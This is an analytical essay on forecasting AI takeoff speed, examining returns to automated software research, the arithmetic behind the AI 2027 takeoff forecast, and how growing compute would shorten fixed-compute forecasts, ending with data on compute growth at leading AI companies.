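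The gain so far seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gain, and conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

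However, an average over 16 points is weak evidence of the rate over the most recent ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The second link is also uncertain, because the figure of 6.5 describes the effect of adding compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect.

### Software progress that depended on growing compute

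All of these estimates of *r* use data from years when compute was growing rapidly, which can make the estimates too high and lead forecasts based on them to overstate the speed of AI progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that this effect is large. They trained small language models using the LSTM, a design common before 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target, which took more compute with either design. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale. By extrapolation, an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2023 training runs.

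A second change also mattered more at larger scales. In 2022, developers learned that they had been making their models too large for the amount of training data, and correcting this made 2023 training runs about 3.7 times as efficient. All the other improvements in the reconstruction together contribute a factor of only 2.6. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 2012–2023 efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress of that period might improve efficiency by a factor of 20, compared with 3,360 at the largest scale.

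They also show how measured progress can continue when researchers discover nothing. In their example, a series of models all use the same modern design but train on more compute every year. Each model is more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM of the same size, so algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year. But the models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so algorithms don't seem to improve by that comparison. A forecaster who used the LSTM comparison would credit researchers with gains that came from buying more chips.

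A company with fixed compute would not necessarily lose 88% of its software progress. A company that froze its compute at the 2023 level while still using LSTMs could have gained the full factor of 352 by inventing the transformer. It would have missed only the growth in the transformer's advantage at larger scales. It might also have trouble finding the next such design, because an algorithm that works best at larger scales may look unimpressive in the tests the company can run. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

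The largest model in their experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. They studied innovations only up to 2023 and didn't test reinforcement learning or better training data. Their total gain of 3,360-fold is also short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 for the same period, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

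Davidson and Houlden's correction for hardware scale allows for some of this problem, but it comes from image recognition. Their final estimate is 1.2, and progress would not accelerate if the true value were 17% lower. For Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07, the same would be true if the value were only about 6% lower. One of his four estimates of efficiency progress is the scale-independent part of Gundlach and colleagues' results, which is about 9% a year. Used alone, it would give a return of only about 0.1. That is too pessimistic for a company that already has a lot of compute, but the answer depends heavily on which gains count as software progress.

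The best reply is that researchers found algorithms that work at large scales because they expected to have more compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company with fixed compute would have a strong incentive to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university labs already do. Past data would then understate what research on fixed compute can achieve, because few of the best-funded researchers have tried it. Nobody knows how many algorithms of this kind exist.

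Forecasters can't solve the problem simply by letting compute grow in the same model. If their estimate of *r* already includes gains that came from growing compute, the model will count those gains twice.

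## How did the AI 2027 takeoff forecast use the assumption?

Kokotajlo and Lifland published their takeoff forecast in April 2025. It no longer represents their views, because the AI Futures Project replaced it that December with a model in which compute grows. The forecast is still a useful example because a reader can redo most of the arithmetic by hand and see how assuming fixed compute changes the result.

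The forecast starts in March 2027, when OpenBrain has a superhuman coder (SC). Three gaps separate SC from artificial superintelligence (ASI). Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans alone would take to cross each gap, and they estimated a progress multiplier for each milestone. A simulation then used both sets of estimates to calculate calendar time.

| Milestone | Projected date (80% range) | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) |
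|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 15% chance of 0 years, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| ASI | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

In the AI 2027 story, ASI arrives in December 2027, four months before the median in the table. Lifland told AXRP that changing the story's takeoff speed would have taken a lot of work. The forecast helped the team space out the milestones, but otherwise it mainly explained their reasoning.

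### What stayed frozen

The forecast assumes that OpenBrain's hardware, the compute for its largest training run and its number of human researchers stay fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected OpenBrain to have the equivalent of about 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. They estimated that 5% of that compute could run 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, equivalent to 50,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best human.

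The takeoff forecast held compute fixed, but AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. At that rate, the stock would grow by more than 80% in the first nine months of takeoff.

### From human-only years to calendar months

The first gap would take four human-only years to cross. AI improves along the way, so the multiplier rises from 5 at the start of the gap to 25 at the end. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolated exponentially between the two values, so the multiplier rises by the same percentage over each equal part of the gap and is about 11 halfway through. Crossing the gap therefore takes less than the 4/5 = 0.8 calendar years it would take if the multiplier stayed at 5.

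Adding up the time spent on each small part of the gap gives:

calendar time = (H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

H is the human-only time, m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and end of the gap, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the first gap, this is:

(4 / 5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln(5) = 0.8 × 0.8 / 1.61 ≈ 0.40 years

The other two gaps work the same way, and the results are close to the medians from the simulation.

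| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier | Formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The published figure for the first gap is lower mainly because the simulation includes the 15% chance that the gap takes no time, which reduces 0.40 years to about a third of a year.

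The three results from the formula add up to 0.86 years, which would put ASI in early 2028. The published median is a little later, in April 2028, because a step can overrun its median by decades but can finish only a few months early.

Each gap would be about five times harder for people than the one before, but would take less calendar time because the average multiplier rises faster than the difficulty. The multiplier averages about 10 in the first gap, 64 in the second and nearly 600 in the third.

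Lifland explained on AXRP that dividing human-only time by a multiplier is legitimate here because both describe the same stage of research. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on the numbers that go into it.

### Where the human-only times come from

Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times were rougher than the multipliers and were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo had ideas about some of the gaps, and Lifland extrapolated from those ideas to the rest.

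For the first gap, they considered four possibilities:

| What it takes to turn an SC into a SAR | Probability | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the first SC is already a SAR or very close | 15% | 0 years |
| New training environments that need no more compute than the SC's did | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that need substantially more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
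| A scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The fixed-compute assumption matters most for training environments that need more compute, such as those that train large teams of AIs on long research projects. A company that could add chips might pay for the bigger training run. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed it couldn't add them, so the human researchers in their forecast have to improve the algorithms until the training fits within the fixed compute limit.

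The takeoff forecast calculated the second gap from an assumption about diminishing returns. In its simplified model, every doubling of cumulative research makes AI labour more valuable by the same factor. It assumed that building an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher would take ten years of research at the 2025 rate, and that reaching SAR would take another five. The total would then be 15 years, or 1.5 times the original ten.

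Since SIAR is twice as far above SAR as SAR is above the median researcher, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to 33.75. Since the first 15 years are already done, the remaining time is:

15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 ≈ 19 years

This result is sensitive to the five-year guess. If the step from median researcher to SAR took ten years instead, the total at SAR would be 20 years, twice the total at median researcher, and the next gap would take 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years.

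Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method for the last gap. They guessed that the distance from SIAR to ASI was 1.5 times the distance from SAR to SIAR. The median inputs give about 80 years, and the simulation's median was 95 years.

The forecast therefore depends on strong returns to software R&D (*r*). Kokotajlo and Lifland started from an *r* of about 4, though their later numbers imply a lower value. In the last gap, the multiplier rises eightfold (three doublings) while cumulative research grows from 34 years to 129 (1.92 doublings), so *r* is 3 / 1.92 = 1.56. The AI Futures Project later calculated the same figure, along with 2.77 at another point in the forecast.

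These values are all above Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that such estimates are too low because they mostly measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match old AI systems, and give too little weight to abilities that the old algorithms could hardly have produced with any amount of compute. They compared this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still not match the best computer. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much higher *r* should be, and they admitted that gains of this kind are harder to measure.

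### How survey answers became multipliers

A company with fixed compute can't run more experiments just because it has more coders. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimated the SC multiplier by listing ways in which fast, cheap coding could get more out of the same chips:

| Effect of superhuman coders | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most important project | 1.5 to 3 times |
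| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Catching bugs early and stopping failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Designing more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 times |

Together, these give a factor of about 5.8, which the AI 2027 takeoff forecast lowered to 5. A similar list for the SAR gave 417, which the forecasters thought was too high, so they relied on surveys instead. This is a reason to doubt the 5 as well, and they acknowledged that the implausible SAR result pointed towards a lower value.

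The first survey-based estimate began with an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. The median respondent expected to work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their current compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading AI companies depends more on compute.

They then imagined that everyone at OpenBrain worked 30 times faster. The chips would be no faster, so each researcher would have a thirtieth as much compute for every hour of thinking. If a tenfold cut leaves 40% of the original speed, a 30-fold cut leaves:

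0.4^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 0.26

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote down this formula but gave the answer as 0.22, apparently by mistake. Their figure makes research about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22), instead of almost 8 times with the correct figure. The error is small compared with the uncertainty in the poll.

Three more adjustments turned this group of faster humans into SARs. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplied progress by 3, and making them all as good as the best one multiplied it by 2.5. Because the AIs were identical, the forecast then roughly halved the result, leaving a multiplier of 26.

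The second estimate came from an earlier survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies. They estimated how fast AI would progress if their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because software accounts for only about half of AI progress, and multiplied it by 2.5 because SARs are as good as the best researcher. The result was 24, and they settled on 25.

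Both estimates include the same factor of 2.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The five employees surveyed were also asked to imagine that compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. Doubling their answers adjusts for compute's direct contribution to AI progress but not for the extra experiments that AI researchers could run on the new chips, so 24 may be too high for a company with fixed compute. Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten describes asking researchers how much AI would help with "only the same amount of compute", but that was not the question in this survey.

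The factor of 2.5 came from a third survey, of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root of the median answer, 6.25, because real companies already employ some of the best researchers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also based the higher multipliers on the same eight people's answers. The median answer for research taste alone was 3.25. A SIAR is two such steps above a SAR, so they multiplied 25 by 3.25², or about 10, to get 250. For ASI, they did a similar calculation, reduced the result to allow for diminishing returns, and got a further factor of 8, which brought the multiplier to 2,000.

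These calculations therefore account for scarce compute only up to the SAR. The rise in the multiplier from 25 to 2,000 rests on the assumption that better research taste makes every experiment more valuable and that a shortage of experiments causes no further loss. At a multiplier of 2,000, a company gets 2,000 weeks of software progress from one week of computing. The poll was about working with a tenth of the compute, so it is weak evidence about such an extreme case. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought such a multiplier was possible because human researchers differ so much in taste, with no sign of a ceiling near the top. They guessed that the best possible AI would be at least 1,000 times better than people at choosing experiments.

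The polls are also weak evidence of how much OpenBrain would gain from more chips. The six safety researchers expected ten times as much compute to make them only about 1.2 times as fast, but human researchers have limited time to design experiments and study the results. A company with tens of thousands of fast AI researchers would have plenty of labour and too few chips, so it would probably gain much more.

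### A million years of research

The upper end of the human-only range for the last gap is a million years. In the same formula, it gives:

(1,000,000 / 250) × (1 − 250/2,000) / ln(8) = 4,000 × 0.875 / 2.08 ≈ 1,700 years

If reaching ASI took a million years of human-only research, OpenBrain would reach it in about the year 3700, still using its chips from 2027. The published range gives the date only as "after 2100", and about 43,000 human-only years would be enough to pass 2100.

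Such numbers arise because the human research team never grows, so each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as long as the one before. Starting from the 15 years of research behind a SAR, 16 doublings take the total to about a million years. A moderate change in the number of doublings needed therefore changes the time enormously.

The next table shows this for two uncertain inputs. One is the human-only time from a median AI researcher to SAR, which has an 80% range of 1 to 25 years. The other is the ratio of the last gap to the gap from SAR to SIAR, which ranges from 0.3 to 7.5.

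| Median researcher to SAR | Relative size of last gap | Human-only time for last gap | Calendar time for last gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 | 80 years | 7 weeks |
| 5 years | 7.5 | 15,000 years | 25 years |
| 25 years | 1.5 | 18,000 years | 30 years |
| 25 years | 3 | 790,000 years | 1,300 years |

The first row uses the median for both inputs and gives seven weeks. Raising either input to the top of its range increases the result to decades. Raising the first input to 25 years and doubling the second increases it to more than a millennium.

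Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that *r* should fall over time, but kept it constant because the effect would be small over a short period. That is reasonable for a gap that takes weeks, but over centuries a falling *r* would matter a great deal and make the tail even longer.

People who estimated the times directly gave much narrower ranges. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch about the gap from SAR to SIAR, assuming SAR arrived in 2027. The forecasters' combined estimate for human-only time was 11.5 years, with an upper end of 27 years instead of 380. They expected the gap to take about one calendar year, longer than the 0.3 years in the main forecast, but their upper end was only 2.1 years. Three people are a small sample, and they gave no estimate for the last gap, but the comparison suggests that the long tail comes largely from the formula.

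Kokotajlo and Lifland think the million-year figure is probably too high. Dividing such a large number by ordinary multipliers is also a problem, because a task might take people a million years if it is beyond human ability, even though a SIAR would find it manageable. They recognized that AI may eventually make discoveries that human civilization never could, which would make the multiplier infinite. But their simulation always used multipliers of 250 and 2,000 for the last gap, however long the human-only time was, and they listed uncertainty about the multipliers among the things they hadn't had time to model. If the multipliers were a thousand times higher for a step that takes people a million years, that step would take less than two calendar years.

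Alternatively, the million years could mean that software has almost no room left to improve at this level of compute. In that case, better AI researchers wouldn't help much without more compute.

### The companion model let compute grow

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, covered the period before the superhuman coder (SC) for the same project and did include growing compute. They attributed half of AI progress in 2024 to compute and half to better algorithms. They expected compute to grow at its usual rate until 2029, then at half that rate, because companies would struggle to keep increasing their investment.

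The AI 2027 takeoff forecast measured the distance to a superhuman coder (SC) in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Its simulation averaged the rates of progress from compute and from algorithms, and AI assistance could speed up only algorithmic progress.

Counting compute growth gives progress a minimum speed. If algorithms stopped improving after 2029, compute would still grow at half its usual rate. Since compute counts for half of progress, AI would still advance at a quarter of the 2024 rate. A gap equal to ten years of progress at the 2024 rate would therefore take at most forty years to close. The takeoff forecast has no such minimum because it holds compute fixed, so when software slows down, all progress does.

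The timelines forecast still had wide ranges. In one version, Lifland thought that an SC might have to handle tasks that take people anywhere from one month to 1,200 years. After he updated the model in May 2025, its median date for SC was 2029 and its 80% range was 2026 to 2052. Another version, which estimated several gaps in ability separately, had a range of 2026 to 2095. These dates aren't directly comparable with the takeoff forecast, because reaching SC is a different problem from reaching ASI, but even 2095 is decades away rather than millennia.

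The same update showed that the details of compute growth matter little over a few years. Revising the compute schedule moved the median date by 2 months in one version and not at all in the other. Accounting better for diminishing returns to software research moved it by 8 and 13 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic later found that they had mistakenly used exponential interpolation for the multiplier between the present and SC. In their example, the multiplier halfway between 1.1 and 8.5 should have been 1.87, but their code gave 3.06. The mistake made their forecast for SC about nine months too early. The takeoff forecast used the same interpolation, but its multipliers started at 5, where the original and corrected methods give almost the same values. The correction would lengthen the first gap from 0.40 to 0.41 years.

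## How much sooner do the milestones come if compute keeps growing?

New chips would only slightly shorten a takeoff that lasts a few months, because a company can't add many in that time. But they could reduce a decades-long takeoff to a few years. The table below shows how a company's compute would compare with its starting stock at two constant growth rates.

| Time since takeoff began | Compute triples every year | Compute grows 1.3-fold every year |
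|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 years | 27 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 years | 59,000 times | 14 times |

The faster rate is close to the recent one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The slower rate applies if money, electricity or chip factories limit growth.

A fixed-compute model in effect sets every number in the table to 1. This is off by a factor of at most 1.4 after four months, but after ten years it is off by a factor of 14 even if compute grows slowly.

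### Three ways new chips speed up progress

A company can use new chips for larger training runs, for more experiments or for more AI researchers.

Larger training runs raise effective compute even if researchers discover nothing new. The relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that tripling training compute adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost half of the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

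Larger training runs can also make existing algorithms more useful, because some work best at large scales. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. In their formula, AI on a fixed stock of compute eventually stops improving, at a level proportional to the square of that stock, so tripling compute would raise the limit ninefold.

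The second use of compute, running experiments, speeds up the search for better software. The appendix to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a formula for this effect, but the simulation doesn't use it because it holds compute constant. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, doubling experiment compute makes software improve 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 times as fast.

New chips can also run more AI researchers. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency, so a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the same AI. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's current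 compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

A company can also get more AI researchers by moving chips from other work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. But that share can't exceed 100%, so adding more AI researchers eventually requires new chips.

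Davidson and Houlden leave this third effect out of their formula, where AI labour depends only on software. If AI labour also doubles when compute doubles, software improves 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as fast under their median values.

### The steady rate of software progress

The equation for software progress can include all of this. Let E be the compute used for experiments and L the amount of AI labour. Research effort is then:

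R = E^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α (alpha) is the weight on experiments. (Davidson and Houlden use the same letter for the weight on labour.) L is proportional to the level of software, A, multiplied by the compute that runs AI researchers. If the company always divides its chips in the same proportions, every use of compute grows in step with the total, C, and research effort becomes:

R ∝ C^α × (A × C)^(1−α) = C × A^(1−α)

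The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For a given level of software, doubling compute doubles research effort. Substituting this into the equation for software progress, in which research effort has the exponent λ and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, gives:

growth rate of A ∝ C^λ / A^(β(1−r)), where r = λ(1−α)/β

When compute is fixed, only A changes. If *r* is below 1, the denominator rises as software improves, so progress keeps slowing.

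When compute grows, the numerator rises too, and the two effects come into balance. If software is improving very quickly, the denominator rises faster than the numerator and progress slows. If software is improving very slowly, the numerator rises faster and progress speeds up. The growth rate stops changing when both rise at the same rate. If g is the growth rate of compute, this happens when:

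β(1−r) × growth rate of A = λ × g

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × g / (1−r)

Cunningham and colleagues show that when software improves at a steady rate, that rate equals the return to research (here λ/β) times the growth rate of research effort. The new chips add g to the growth rate of research effort, and better AI adds (1−α) times the growth rate of software. Solving for the growth rate of software also gives the formula above.

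Suppose *r* is 0.7 and λ/β is 1. Software then improves 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 times as fast as compute grows, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). If compute triples every year (0.48 OOMs), software progress settles at 1.6 OOMs a year. If compute grows 1.3-fold a year, software progress settles at 0.38 OOMs a year, or about 2.4-fold. With fixed compute, the rate would fall towards zero.

The closer *r* is to 1, the faster software improves for a given growth rate of compute. With *r* at 0.9 and α still at 0.3, software would improve about 13 times as fast as compute grows. If *r* is above 1, software progress has no steady rate because it accelerates even on fixed compute, and new chips add to the acceleration.

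### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not a forecast. A company has just automated AI research, and its software is improving by 5 OOMs a year, about ten times the recent pace. It needs 6 OOMs more effective compute to reach its goal. Its software can improve without limit, α is 0.3, and λ is 1, so researchers never duplicate each other's work. β is 0.467 in the fast case and 1 in the slow case, which makes *r* 1.5 and 0.7 respectively.

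| | Fixed compute | Compute grows 1.3-fold a year | Compute triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast case (*r* = 1.5) | 4.3 months | 4.1 months | 3.6 months |
| Slow case (*r* = 0.7) | 18 years | 5.3 years | 2.1 years |

In the fast case, the milestones come at most three weeks sooner if compute keeps growing. Even that may overstate the difference, because larger training runs don't help the company until it has finished training a new model. Chan and colleagues note that leading training runs can take three months or more.

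In the slow case, assuming fixed compute adds 13 to 16 years to the forecast. With compute fixed, each tenfold improvement in software takes twice as long as the one before, so the first takes three and a half months and the sixth takes nine years. By the end, software is improving by only 20% a year.

Ord justifies holding compute constant by assuming that it grows much more slowly than software improves. In the slow case, this assumption fails long before the company reaches its goal. After less than three years on fixed compute, software progress would be slower than the growth of a chip stock that tripled every year. For a chip stock that grew 1.3-fold a year, this would take about twelve years.

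The next table separates the three uses of new chips in the slow case, with compute tripling every year. Each row adds one use to those in the row above.

| What the new chips do | Time to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| No new chips | 18 years |
| Larger training runs | 4.2 years |
| Experiments as well | 3.3 years |
| AI researchers as well | 2.1 years |

Larger training runs save the most time because they replace the slowest software progress. When all three uses grow, the company has about ten times its original compute by the time it reaches the goal. The new chips provide one of the six OOMs directly, so software has to provide only five. Those five would take nine years on fixed compute, but more experiments and more AI researchers shorten that to about two.

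The fast case would also be shorter if the company could get more compute immediately. If the company doubled its chips on the first day and added none after that, the fast case would take 2.1 months instead of 4.3, and the slow case would take 7.3 years instead of 18. The fast case hardly changes when compute grows at a realistic rate because the company reaches its goal before many new chips arrive.

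The size of the gap depends on the other inputs too. If λ is 0.6, the median Davidson and Houlden use, and *r* is still 0.7, the goal takes 5.3 years with fixed compute and 1.8 years with compute tripling every year. The fixed-compute estimate is about three times too long in this case, instead of more than eight times.

The value of *r* could be above or below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in this range and nothing else limited progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But Davidson and Houlden's range goes down to 0.4. A forecast that draws *r* from such a wide range will include both fast and slow takeoffs, and letting compute grow would greatly shorten the slowest ones but barely change the fastest.

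### What if experiments have to grow too?

The derivation assumes that a company with three times as much compute can run three times as many useful experiments. But in one of Whitfill and Wu's models, researchers have to test ideas at nearly the scale of a leading training run. The number of experiments then depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which stays the same if both triple.

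New chips then increase research effort only by running more AI researchers. The steady growth rate of software becomes:

growth rate of A = r × g / (1−r)

With *r* at 0.7, software improves 2.3 times as fast as compute grows, instead of 3.3 times. In the slow case, reaching the goal takes 2.5 years instead of 2.1 if compute triples every year, and 6.0 years instead of 5.3 if it grows 1.3-fold. Accounting for the objection removes only a small part of the time saved, because larger training runs still help directly and AI labour still grows.

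This calculation assumes that AI labour can partly replace experiments. If it can't replace them at all, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, new chips don't speed up software research, and their only benefit is larger training runs.

| If AI labour can't replace experiments | Fixed compute | Compute triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.467 (the fast case above) | 117 years | 5.8 years |
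| β = 1 (the slow case above) | 87,000 years | 8.4 years |

If compute grew 1.3-fold a year instead, the milestone in the second row would take about 30 years. A strict bottleneck therefore rules out a takeoff of a few months in this example, but it also makes the fixed-compute answers far less realistic. Forecasters who expect scarce experiments to slow AI progress have more reason to include compute growth, since compute would then account for more of the progress.

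A company might also avoid part of the bottleneck by letting its training runs grow more slowly than its stock of chips, which would leave more compute for experiments. It could also rely more on small experiments, though Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed.

### What if compute growth slows?

Compute may not keep tripling, or even growing 1.3-fold, every year, so the next table shows how long the slow case would take if growth slowed or stopped.

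| What happens to compute | Time to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| It never grows | 18 years |
| It triples over the first year, then stops growing | 4.7 years |
| It triples over the first year, then grows 1.3-fold a year | 3.2 years |
| It triples every year | 2.1 years |

One year of rapid compute growth saves more than thirteen years, even if the company never gets another chip afterward. Chips that arrive early speed up all later research and reduce the software progress the company needs. In the slow case, the fixed-compute answer is roughly right only if compute stops growing almost as soon as takeoff begins.

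Later compute growth matters more for more distant goals. If compute stops growing and *r* is below 1, software progress starts to slow again, as it does in a fixed-compute model. An early stop would therefore delay a company that needed 12 OOMs more than one that needed 6.

Compute growth could also speed up. The example treats it as independent of AI progress, but more capable AI would bring in more revenue, which could pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model and find that progress can accelerate even if the software loop is too weak on its own. In their formula, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7, the loops that run through revenue have to contribute more than 0.3. The paper doesn't estimate how strong those loops are. They work more slowly than the software loop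 because the company has to earn the money and wait for the chips.

### Comparing a forecast with compute's doubling time

A reader can estimate how growing compute would change a fixed-compute forecast without rebuilding its model, because in the equation above, extra compute speeds up research by the same factor at every level of software. If λ is 1, one year of research with three times the compute achieves as much as three years with the original amount.

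A company whose compute triples every year therefore fits 1.8 years of fixed-compute research into its first year, 5.5 years into its second and 16.4 years into its third. These figures use the average amount of compute during each year. Let T be the time a forecast gives for fixed compute, and let g be the natural logarithm of compute's yearly growth factor (1.10 if compute triples, 0.26 if it grows 1.3-fold). The corrected time is:

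T with growing compute = ln(1 + λgT) / (λg)

The formula doesn't contain *r* because the company has to do the same research whether software progress is accelerating or slowing down. It therefore works even if *r* falls as software approaches its limits. The table below applies the formula with λ = 1.

| Forecast with fixed compute | If compute grows 1.3-fold a year | If compute triples every year |
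|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.8 months | 3.4 months |
| 1 year | 11 months | 8 months |
| 10 years | 4.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 70 years | 11 years | 4.0 years |
| 1,700 years | 23 years | 6.9 years |

The last row shows how long the final step would take under the AI 2027 takeoff forecast if humans alone would need a million years of research to complete it. That forecast used a different method, so the correction for this row is only rough.

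The corrected times could be too long, because the formula counts faster research but leaves out the direct benefit of larger training runs. In the worked example, the formula shortens 18 years to 2.8, while the full calculation gives 2.1. The corrected times could instead be too short if researchers duplicate each other's work or if experiments have to grow with training runs. With λ at 0.6, a 70-year forecast falls to 5.8 years if compute triples every year and to 16 years if it grows 1.3-fold every year.

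A quick check is to compare the forecast with the time compute takes to double. That is about seven and a half months if compute triples every year, and about two years and eight months if it grows 1.3-fold a year.

| Length of the fixed-compute forecast | How much compute growth shortens it (λ = 1) |
|---|---|
| A quarter of a doubling time | 8% |
| One doubling time | 24% |
| Ten doubling times | 70% |
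| A hundred doubling times | 94% |

A fixed-compute forecast needs little correction over a period much shorter than compute's doubling time, but over many doubling times it is of little use for predicting when milestones will arrive unless compute stops growing.

The check should cover a forecast's whole range, because the median can pass while the upper end fails. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast had a median of about a year and an upper end of more than seventy years. The same project projected that compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, doubling about every ten months. At that rate, the formula shortens one year to about nine months and seventy years to five.

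Some models never reach the goal on fixed compute, so they give no arrival date to correct. In some simulations by the AI Futures Project, for example, the intelligence explosion fizzles out and the company needs more compute to reach superintelligence. The wait then depends on how far software falls short and how fast compute grows. If software falls one order of magnitude short, a company whose compute triples every year can make up the difference in about two years, while one whose compute grows 1.3-fold a year needs almost nine.

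All of these corrections depend on the company getting the chips. To shrink seventy years to five with compute growing 2.25-fold a year, it would need nearly 60 times its original compute by the end of the fifth year.

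## How fast is compute growing, and what could stop it?

AI compute is growing between 2.5-fold and fivefold a year, depending on the measure. The leading companies have added compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can't do for many more years. Their growth will therefore probably slow around the end of the decade, but compute would keep growing even then. A company's stock of chips would probably stay constant for decades only if someone deliberately kept it constant.

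### Three growth rates

The compute used to train a leading language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Companies achieved this by using more chips at once, buying better chips and training for longer. The figure is less certain for the last two years, because companies now publish little about their training runs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that public estimates for its Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

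A company's total compute also includes the chips that run experiments and serve customers. The best data are for OpenAI, which has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses these disclosures to estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about fourfold a year.

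Anthropic's compute may be growing faster than OpenAI's. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, because the amount of compute a dollar buys changes. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, but the price of renting chips rose by about 30% in early 2026 because they were scarce.

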